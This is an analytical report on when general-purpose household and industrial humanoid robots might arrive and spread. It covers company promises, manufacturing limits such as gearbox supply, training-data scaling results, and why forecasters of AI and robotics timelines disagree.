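Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Rivière and Denain list the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at $13,500. 1X's NEO, at $20,000, is only a dollar over the question's price limit. The uncertainty is about what counts as "general-purpose" and "learning". The question's title gives no success rate, so a robot that watched a video of someone making a bed and then managed it half the time might satisfy one judge but not another. This ambiguity may explain why forecasters thought such a robot fairly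 likely before 2030 but didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032.

Professional forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree even about warehouses, where robots have been used most. Nathan Metzger thinks it "nearly inevitable" that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky considers humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive, clumsy and energy-inefficient. Yann Rivière, coauthor of the Epoch AI assessment, adds that replacing seven million workers would take a huge number of robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) covers production limits.

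### What Tesla, Figure and 1X promised

The boldest forecasts come from people who sell robots or invest in them. According to *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), Elon Musk of Tesla and Brett Adcock, the head of the humanoid maker Figure, have predicted between 1 billion and 10 billion humanoids by 2040. Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060, Fortune (2026) reported. The companies' promises about their next products are easier to judge, because none of these forecasts can be checked for many years.

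In August 2021, Musk said that Tesla would probably have a prototype humanoid robot the following year, and in September 2022 one walked on stage. In June 2024, he told shareholders to expect more than 1,000 of the robots, called Optimus, to be working at Tesla in 2025. But in January 2026, he told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus in a material way. As with driverless cars, Tesla showed a prototype on time but was late in putting a large number of machines to work.

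Figure has got further in factories. The company said its robots had been with a paying customer since December 2024, according to The Robot Report (2026). Its best-known job was at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months. This was real work, but only one repetitive task in a fixed place.

Figure's aim for its latest model, Figure 03, is much broader. Stylus' *Humanoid Tech Enters the Home* describes the goal as a robot that can do any human task and learn by watching people. In early 2025, Figure said it would begin testing in homes that year. A year later, Rivière and Denain credited the company with the most complete demonstration of a robot loading and unloading a dishwasher and adding detergent. But the robot did not handle cutlery, and Figure had not shown that it could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

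1X, a Norwegian-American company, has made the most specific offer to households. In October 2025 it began taking orders for its NEO robot, at $20,000 or about $500 a month, and promised the first deliveries in 2026. Rivière and Denain estimate that a $20,000 robot could pay for itself in around two years if it could do all the work of a weekly cleaner who charges $175 a visit.

NEO is not fully autonomous. 1X says its staff can supervise the robot remotely during difficult tasks, according to Stuff, which notes that they may see and hear what happens in the home. A remote operator can similarly take over Isaac, a household robot from Weave Robotics. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots at home* (2026) predicts that such help will be normal in the first generation, and says useful autonomous humanoids for most households are more likely in the 2030s. New Market Pitch sells market research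 on humanoids, so it has little incentive to understate their prospects.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, also makes demonstrations hard to interpret. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but people were controlling much of what they did. Rivière and Denain suspect that 1X's video of NEO watering plants did not show the robot acting on its own.

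Remote help is still a sensible way to start, as it was for driverless taxis, and each intervention can become a new training example. But at the same rate of help, a slower robot needs more of the remote worker's time per chore. If a chore takes a person one hour and a robot five, and a remote worker controls the robot for a tenth of those five hours, the worker spends 30 minutes, half as long as doing the chore by hand. If the robot takes ten hours, the worker spends a full hour, and the robot saves no human labor.

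## How fast could robots spread once they work?

If a company began selling a robot that could do most manual work, demand would be enormous, but manufacturing would limit how fast robots could spread. Epoch AI estimates that if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could be making at least 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Buyers would then have to find work for them, keep them running and make them safe to be near. Some researchers expect this to take decades. Others think robots would soon build more robots, doubling output every year or faster.

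### How many robots could factories make?

Denain and Rivière's estimate, made for Epoch AI in April 2026, begins with the roughly 16,000 humanoids that factories made in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, and if that continued, factories would be making about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. They have more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds (four-legged robots), which customers already use for inspection and security.

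They then looked at cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after demand rose.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
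| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× |

In the cases judged most comparable, the growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes US rubber production, which started from almost nothing, and drones, whose growth sped up only a little.

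Denain and Rivière assume that growth in humanoid production slows to a doubling every nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. At that rate, output multiplies by 2.5 each year. A demand shock would raise that multiple to between 3.5 and 5.5, and they estimate that three years of such growth would bring output to 10 to 30 million a year.

They also estimated the limits directly, because history doesn't show which part of the supply chain would run short. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost isn't a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with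 roughly 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Parts limit robot production more than buildings or workers do. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but a humanoid also needs precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The design that Denain and Rivière use has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry used any. Robots with elaborate hands could need three times as many reducers.

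Reducer suppliers can expand because their factories don't need the clean rooms that chipmaking does. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think a demand shock could increase it 10- to 30-fold. The next table combines their estimates for factories and parts. Its figures are annual production rates at the end of 2030, so total output for that year would be lower.

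| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

They give no such range for wheeled robots or robotic arms. In 2025, factories made 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 570,000 robotic arms. The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million suggested by history because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. All the ranges also depend on a robot good enough to cause the shock, which nobody had by December 2026.

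### A humanoid in one American home in ten

Brooks criticizes the head of a humanoid company for claiming that its robots will be in 10% of US households by 2030. He says no technology has ever spread nearly that fast. The United States has about 130 million households, so 10% would mean about 13 million robots.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from about 22,000 to more than 40,000. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, which leaves about 22,000 for the first half (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Another firm, IDC, put the first half at nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000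 for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). These sources may define "humanoid" differently.

If the fourth quarter merely matches the third, Counterpoint's total for 2026 will be about 55,000. Suppose output then multiplies by g every year, and every humanoid made anywhere from 2027 to 2030 goes to an American home and still works at the end. The claim comes true if

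55,000 × (g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = 13 million

which gives g ≈ 3.6. Doubling the Chinese body's half-year figure to get a higher starting point lowers g only to about 3.3. The other assumptions matter more.

| Deadline | Share of the world's new humanoids going to US homes | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | All | 3.6× |
| End of 2030 | Half | 4.4× |
| End of 2030 | One in ten | 6.7× |
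| End of 2029 | All | 5.8× |

Synthetic rubber grew the fastest of Denain and Rivière's historical cases, at 4.65 times a year. Even at that rate, American homes would have to receive about 40% of the world's humanoids for 13 million to be there by the end of 2030. If "by 2030" means before 2030 begins, the industry would have to grow faster than any of the historical cases, even if every robot went to the United States.

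Brooks goes too far if his statement covers factory output, since American tank production grew more than 3.6-fold a year. Humanoid output grew about 3.4-fold in 2026, if Epoch AI's figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's for 2026 are comparable. But the tanks worked and the army was buying them, whereas 13 million families would each have to decide to spend perhaps $20,000 on a humanoid, or $260 billion in total. Factories would also have to keep up the pace at far higher volumes, making 720,000 humanoids in 2028, more than today's supply of reducers allows, and over 9 million in 2030. The chief executive was also talking about one company's robots, while these calculations cover the whole industry.

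### What happens after a robot leaves the factory

In China, factories can already build humanoids faster than customers can find useful work for them. PrimeBOT said its total output of "personal robots" rose from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). At that rate it would make 130,000 a year, more than twice the worldwide total Counterpoint considers likely for 2026. But Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says the next test is whether robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Unitree's CEO admits that today's humanoids aren't capable enough for mass deployment, and universities and research institutions still make up much of the company's customer base (eWeek, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'*).

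Whether a robot is cheap depends on local wages. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. More generally,

hours to pay back = price / (hourly wage × speed relative to a person − hourly running cost)

In Binder's example, the robot is as fast as a person and costs nothing to run, so it needs 1,000 hours to pay for itself. If labor instead costs $5 an hour and the robot works at a quarter of a person's speed, it saves $1.25 an hour and needs 24,000 hours, or nearly three years without a break. If repairs, electricity and supervision cost more than $1.25 an hour, it never pays for itself. The Chinese carmaker XPENG seems to have had this problem in its own factory, where its robot's hands wore out in a month and the robot cost more than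 a worker's wages, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)*. Capable robots would therefore probably spread first in countries with high wages, even if most were made in China.

Safety rules could keep humanoids out of many workplaces, however cheap the robots become. The stop button on an industrial robot makes it safe by cutting its power, but a robot balancing on two legs can fall when it loses power. Brooks cites a December 2025 report in The Information that humanoid companies were struggling to meet safety standards. A standard for humanoids would need to define another safe state, such as sitting down, which the robot would have to reach even when part of its software had failed. Until such a standard exists, a company can put a barrier around the robot, but that rules out nursing, housework and most other jobs alongside people.

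A smaller robot is much less dangerous when it falls. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with 16 times the energy. Brooks suspects this is why many companies now make light humanoids. But Unitree's G1 is the size of a child, so its low price doesn't show that a robot strong enough to lift an adult would be cheap.

Liability could also slow adoption. One company owns and runs a robotaxi, but a household robot may have an owner, a manufacturer and a remote operator, and a court may have to decide which of them pays if it injures someone. Because robots of the same model share software, a serious injury in one home could force the manufacturer to stop all of them until it found the cause.

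Maintenance could also slow the spread of robots. If each of 13 million household robots needed two hours of a technician's time a month, maintaining them would take more than 170,000 full-time technicians. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a robot company whose hardware worked fine. Six years later, the company was much bigger but still not everywhere. The speaker doesn't know exactly why, but suspects a combination of repairs, human labor for maintenance and thin profit margins.

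Employers may also have to reorganize their workplaces before robots save them much money. When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Humanoid companies hope to avoid this delay by selling robots that fit into places designed for people. Binder, however, expects companies to eventually redesign the work for machines, for example by mounting a tool directly on a robot arm instead of giving the robot fingers to hold it.

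### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but "on the timescale of decades" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the full argument. The electrification of factories is one of the main comparisons in Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has limits on its speed, and better AI removes only some of them. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), argues that many of the obstacles lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They point to air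 traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

Driverless cars show how safety can slow the spread of physical machines. Developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safer, but they could put more cars on the road only as safety improved. This process took decades. A robot that works near children or hot stoves would face the same problem.

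They also distinguish between having access to a technology and using it heavily. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Another example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections instead show the profession growing for decades.

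AI weather models are a counterexample, since they reached ordinary phones within about four years. But they also partly support the argument, because forecasters already had satellites, computers and a daily routine that a new model could fit into, and household robots have no equivalent.

*ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. Tractors couldn't help people design better tractors or show farmers how to reorganize their farms. If AI can do both kinds of work, the later stages might take far less time than they did for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

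They give good reasons to expect a delay but little help in estimating its length. "Decades" could mean 20 years or 60, and they say that rapid progress in AI's abilities shouldn't make anyone doubt their argument.

### The case for an industrial explosion

In 2025 researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, made nearly the opposite argument. Factories today need people, so the number of available workers limits production. If AI and robots could do all the work of making robots, including mining the metal and building the power stations, that limit would disappear. Robots would build more factories, which would make more robots.

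In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this "industrial explosion" into three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Next, automated factories make copies of themselves. Finally, machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss doubling times as short as a week and how natural resources might limit growth.

In this account, each doubling of output takes less time than the last because the robots also improve the technology. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take about four and a half years instead of ten.

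Binder makes a more cautious version of the argument, which assumes no new technology and no self-improving AI. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry holds. Binder then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if machines did all the work and everything it made were reinvested. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

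Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. The robots are such a small part of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow growth.

The start would be slower, because the economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build them quickly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. This roughly matches Denain and Rivière's historical estimate, but it is more than they consider likely by 2030 given the supply of reducers.

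This argument is more than an extrapolation from a graph because it uses input-output tables, which are real data about physical production. But everything else in it depends on machines being able to do all the work, which the tables can't establish. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. These examples show that a well-controlled machine can do skilled work, but not that it can do so cheaply, for years, without a technician nearby.

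Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate, but argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold without more workers. This holds only if people can move freely into the remaining tasks. If those include repairing gearboxes or approving power lines, a laid-off accountant can't simply take over.

Binder also replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error", since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder adds that AI workers would spread more like new employees than like cars or trains, because they could learn a workplace's routines for themselves. The first point is reasonable for someone thinking about the whole century, but a five-year delay could decide whether a forecast for 2035 comes true.

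The second point is easier to test, because it implies that each new site should take less human effort to set up than the last. Waymo's record includes evidence for both sides. It opened to everyone much faster in San Diego and Tampa than in Dallas, but six years after its first public driverless rides, it had only about 1% of the American ride-hailing market.

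## Why do informed forecasters disagree so widely?

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described humanoid robots as "a few-years-away problem". Six months later Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Scientific American quotes both men to show how widely people who work on robots disagree. Forecasts like these depend heavily on whether the forecaster thinks robots can learn from data as chatbots did, and whether they think AI that does research will also speed up physical work.

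### Can robots learn the way language models did?

According to *Embodied intelligence in 2026*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at checkers or intelligence tests but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty, whereas abstract reasoning is recent.

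To pick up a wine glass, a robot has to locate the glass exactly, move its fingertips to it and close them correctly. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that no robot can do this, presumably meaning with any glass in any kitchen. The paradox looks weaker for legs, now that a humanoid has beaten the human half-marathon record, so forecasters disagree mostly about hands.

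One reason for doubt is the shortage of robot data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of teleoperated robot data at the time held about one year of data. At that rate, Goldberg writes, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized data set would be 100,000 years away.

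That figure measures the size of the gap, not the time needed to close it, because data collection is speeding up. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2025 blog post in which the company Generalist AI described training on more than 270,000 hours, or 31 years, of manipulation data. The largest data set would have to grow about 3,200-fold from there to match Goldberg's figure. That would take three and a half years, until 2029, if it grew tenfold every year, but nearly 12 years, until 2037, if it only doubled every year. Paying more people to record data could also shorten the wait, since about 440,000 people working full time would produce 100,000 years of data in one year.

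But hours are a crude measure of data. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years, all from robots handling parcels. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that varied data is often more useful than more examples of the same situation.

Goldberg doubts that cheaper sources of data can fill the gap soon. Simulation works for walking and flying, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering precise finger movements from flat images is very difficult. Goldberg therefore wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then have those robots collect data as they work. Goldberg still expects learning from data to prevail eventually.

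Brooks's objection would apply even if robots had unlimited video. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that speech recognition, image labeling and language models all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to capture, store and transmit. Nobody has comparable technology for touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 light-pressure receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and video records none of what they detect.

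He describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. She still lit it, which suggests that fingertip touch makes people much faster and surer but isn't essential. But she had learned to light matches with her sense of touch intact and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, while a robot that learns only from video has neither advantage.

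*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested learning from video five months after Brooks's essay. The researchers trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video, using software to estimate how people's hands moved. They then gave it up to 100 robot demonstrations of each of five tasks, such as separating one card from a deck or drawing liquid into a syringe. The robot had hands with 22 controllable joints and relied on cameras and its own joint positions, not on touch. Its average score was 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of human video and 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

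Rough estimates of hand movements from video clearly helped, which is good evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. But the scores include partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. The robot still needed its own demonstrations, too.

Zheng and colleagues found that the model's error in predicting hand movements fell by the same amount each time the data doubled:

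error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

D is given in hours of video, but it must mean thousands of hours, because otherwise the formula would give a negative error at 20,000 hours. Even in thousands, the predicted error reaches zero at about 3 million hours, or 340 years of video. Errors can't reach zero on a task this messy, so the trend has to flatten before that point, long before robots have as much data as chatbots.

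The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi avoided the shortage of robots by having people record over 100,000 hours with handheld grippers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports how much these recordings helped on four household tasks, such as tidying a sofa, in places and with objects the robot had not seen in training. The comparison used up to 20,000 hours of the recordings.

| Hours of handheld recordings | Success rate |
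|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

After the first 2,500 hours, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. As a formula, this is roughly

failure rate = 25% × (hours / 20,000)^(−0.3)

If the trend continued, the robot would reach 90% success at about 420,000 hours of data, four times what Xiaomi has already collected. Reaching 99% would take about 900 million hours, or roughly Goldberg's 100,000 years. A 90% success rate is enough for an impressive demonstration, but few people would accept it in a robot that handles their dishes. Four tasks are too few to support a forecast that far out, but the extrapolation shows how an optimist and a skeptic can both find support in the same results.

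Companies can also improve robots without collecting many more hours of data. Doubling the size of Xiaomi's model raised its success rate from 75% to 79%. After further training on four new tasks, with an average of nine hours of data per task, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a model from Physical Intelligence. Transfer was much weaker when a task required a new combination of skills. In simulated kitchens, the model succeeded at 80% of simple tasks but only 32% of unfamiliar multi-step ones. Progress is fast, since the previous best on the unfamiliar tasks was 15%, but a general-purpose robot would face such combinations constantly.

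Wider reviews support both sides too. *Physical AI* cites Sartor and Thompson's meta-analysis of 327 papers, which found that robots generally improve predictably with more data, larger models and more computing power, and do so faster than language models. But *Physical AI* also says researchers have not yet established a dependable link between a model's prediction error and its success at real tasks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) still describes scaling laws in robotics as largely an open question. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a robot can cope well with new settings and still lack physical precision.

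### Would automated AI research speed up robotics?

A forecaster who accepts that robots need far more data could still expect capable robots soon if they think AI is about to take over AI research. That AI would build better AI, which would do the research faster still, and some of that progress might reach robots.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts some of the earliest dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

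Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI soon. Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

| Forecaster | What the AI would have to do | Forecast |
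|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Perform the mental tasks that people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Show the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
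| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs | Median of 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

These dates are more than 20 years apart, partly because the definitions differ and partly because LEAP asked its experts before METR published its estimate. None of the definitions requires a machine to do physical work, so none of the dates, including LEAP's, is a forecast for robots.

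Automated research could still help robotics a great deal. A robot model is software, and AI could invent better ways to train it or build simulators that handle friction properly. AI already does some of the routine work. Xiaomi used a vision-language model to describe its 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks. One person watching them at normal speed would have needed about 50 years of full-time work.

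Roboticists reply that experiments and hardware take time. Brooks expects research on touch, like hardware in general, to take many years to reach products. He says nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. An AI might design a better finger in an afternoon, but testing whether it lasts 5,000 hours would take about seven months of running it nonstop, unless the company could find a reliable way to speed up the wear.

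The disagreement comes down to how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share p of a project s times as fast, then

new duration = old duration × (1 − p + p / s)

If thinking, programming and training models take up 60% of a ten-year robot project, and AI makes them ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast research would leave four years of building and testing. If those tasks take up 90% of the project, the same speedup cuts it to 1.9 years. Companies can also shorten the physical part by testing a thousand robots at once, although that helps much less when each test depends on the result of the last.

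METR's estimate covers progress in AI, not robotics, so it doesn't give the share for robots. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could reasonably expect good household robots in 2029 or 2037.

### Which past technology is the best guide?

Both sides also appeal to history. Optimists often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, for example in chess and Go. The recent surprises in mathematics and programming strengthen their case. Skeptics can point to driverless cars, which took 15 years to get from a desert race to a public taxi service, and to robot hands. A computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks in 1961, and most robot hands still have two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

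The choice of precedent can matter more than any new evidence. Imagine two forecasters who agree that useful household robots have a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 if they develop like recent software, and a 20% chance if they develop like driverless cars. One gives the software precedent 70% of the weight, and the other gives it 30%. Their overall forecasts are

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

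Forecasters can't agree until they use the same precedent, and robots resemble both software and physical machinery. A company can improve a robot's software overnight with an update, as with a chatbot, but an update won't fix a worn gearbox. The right precedent also depends on the job, since a robot that lifts elderly people needs a much better safety record than one that folds towels.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In August 2026, for example, three members of the AI Futures Project used the same model, each with their own assumptions, to forecast when AI would fully automate programming at a leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues report that their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and that the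 last forecast had an 80% interval extending to 2070.

Their forecasts also change a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model did. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it had moved again, to November 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a date that moves two years in eight months is a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

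Even if forecasters agreed about what machines will be able to do, they would still disagree widely about the results. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, similar to LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what AI this capable would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. This resembles the dispute between those who expect robots to spread over decades and those who expect an industrial explosion.

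### What a median hides

LEAP's forecasts vary about as much because experts disagree as because each expert is unsure. As a formula, the split is

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' forecasts

Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If the experts settled every dispute but each remained as unsure as before, the variance would fall by about half. The width of the range depends on the square root of the variance, so it would shrink only to 0.7 of its former size (√0.49). A 20-year range would still span 14 years.

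By the same arithmetic, a published range can be too narrow. For LEAP's AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. That 26-year range reflects only a typical expert's own uncertainty. If disagreement among experts widens the range as much here as it does across LEAP's questions in general, the range for the whole panel is closer to 37 years.

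A median can also hide how experts disagree. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The median would also have been 60% if every expert had been unsure and said about 60%. In that case, a planner could do little except wait for evidence or prepare for several outcomes. But when confident experts contradict each other, it is worth finding out what one side knows or assumes that the other does not.

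Professional background explains little of this disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar forecasts on LEAP's questions. But the panel's published categories don't separate roboticists from other computer scientists, so they don't show whether roboticists expect robots later than others do.

### Who gains from a forecast, and who gives one

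People who predict rapid progress in robotics often have a financial interest in being believed. Nvidia sells chips for training robots, and Musk needs investors to believe his claim that Tesla's humanoid could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Brooks says venture capitalists who expect humanoids to take over most human jobs in two years have asked why his company builds wheeled warehouse robots.

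Skeptics have interests as well. If investors accept Brooks's argument, wheeled robots look like a better investment, and he thinks university researchers would make better use of some of the money going to humanoid companies. Goldberg recommends combining AI with conventional engineering, which is how Ambi Robotics builds its products. Members of the AI Futures Project, who don't sell robots, want companies to pause or slow the development of advanced AI, and early forecasts make that case more urgent.

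Having an interest in a forecast doesn't make it wrong, and a founder may have started a company because they already believed the forecast. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples include Goldberg's concession that data will eventually win and the admission by Unitree's chief executive that today's humanoids aren't ready for mass deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

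Agreement among forecasters can also be misleading. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several prominent people reconsidering their forecast dates after METR's report, although many skeptics remained. Forecasts that change because of the same report are not independent evidence, since an error in the report would affect them all.

Selection matters even before anyone makes a forecast, because it affects the data that forecasters start from. In August Lifland and colleagues published a simple model of when AI will fully automate programming at a leading company. It depends on "uplift", the number of times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In Kokotajlo's version, full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20, and the amount above 1 doubles every five months, so

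months until full automation = 5 × log₂(19 / (current uplift − 1))

Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, which gives a forecast of September 2027. A METR study found no more than 1.2, which gives May 2029. Kokotajlo used 2, which gives May 2028. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much their company's product helps them. METR thinks its own result is too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to join a study in which they might have to work without it.
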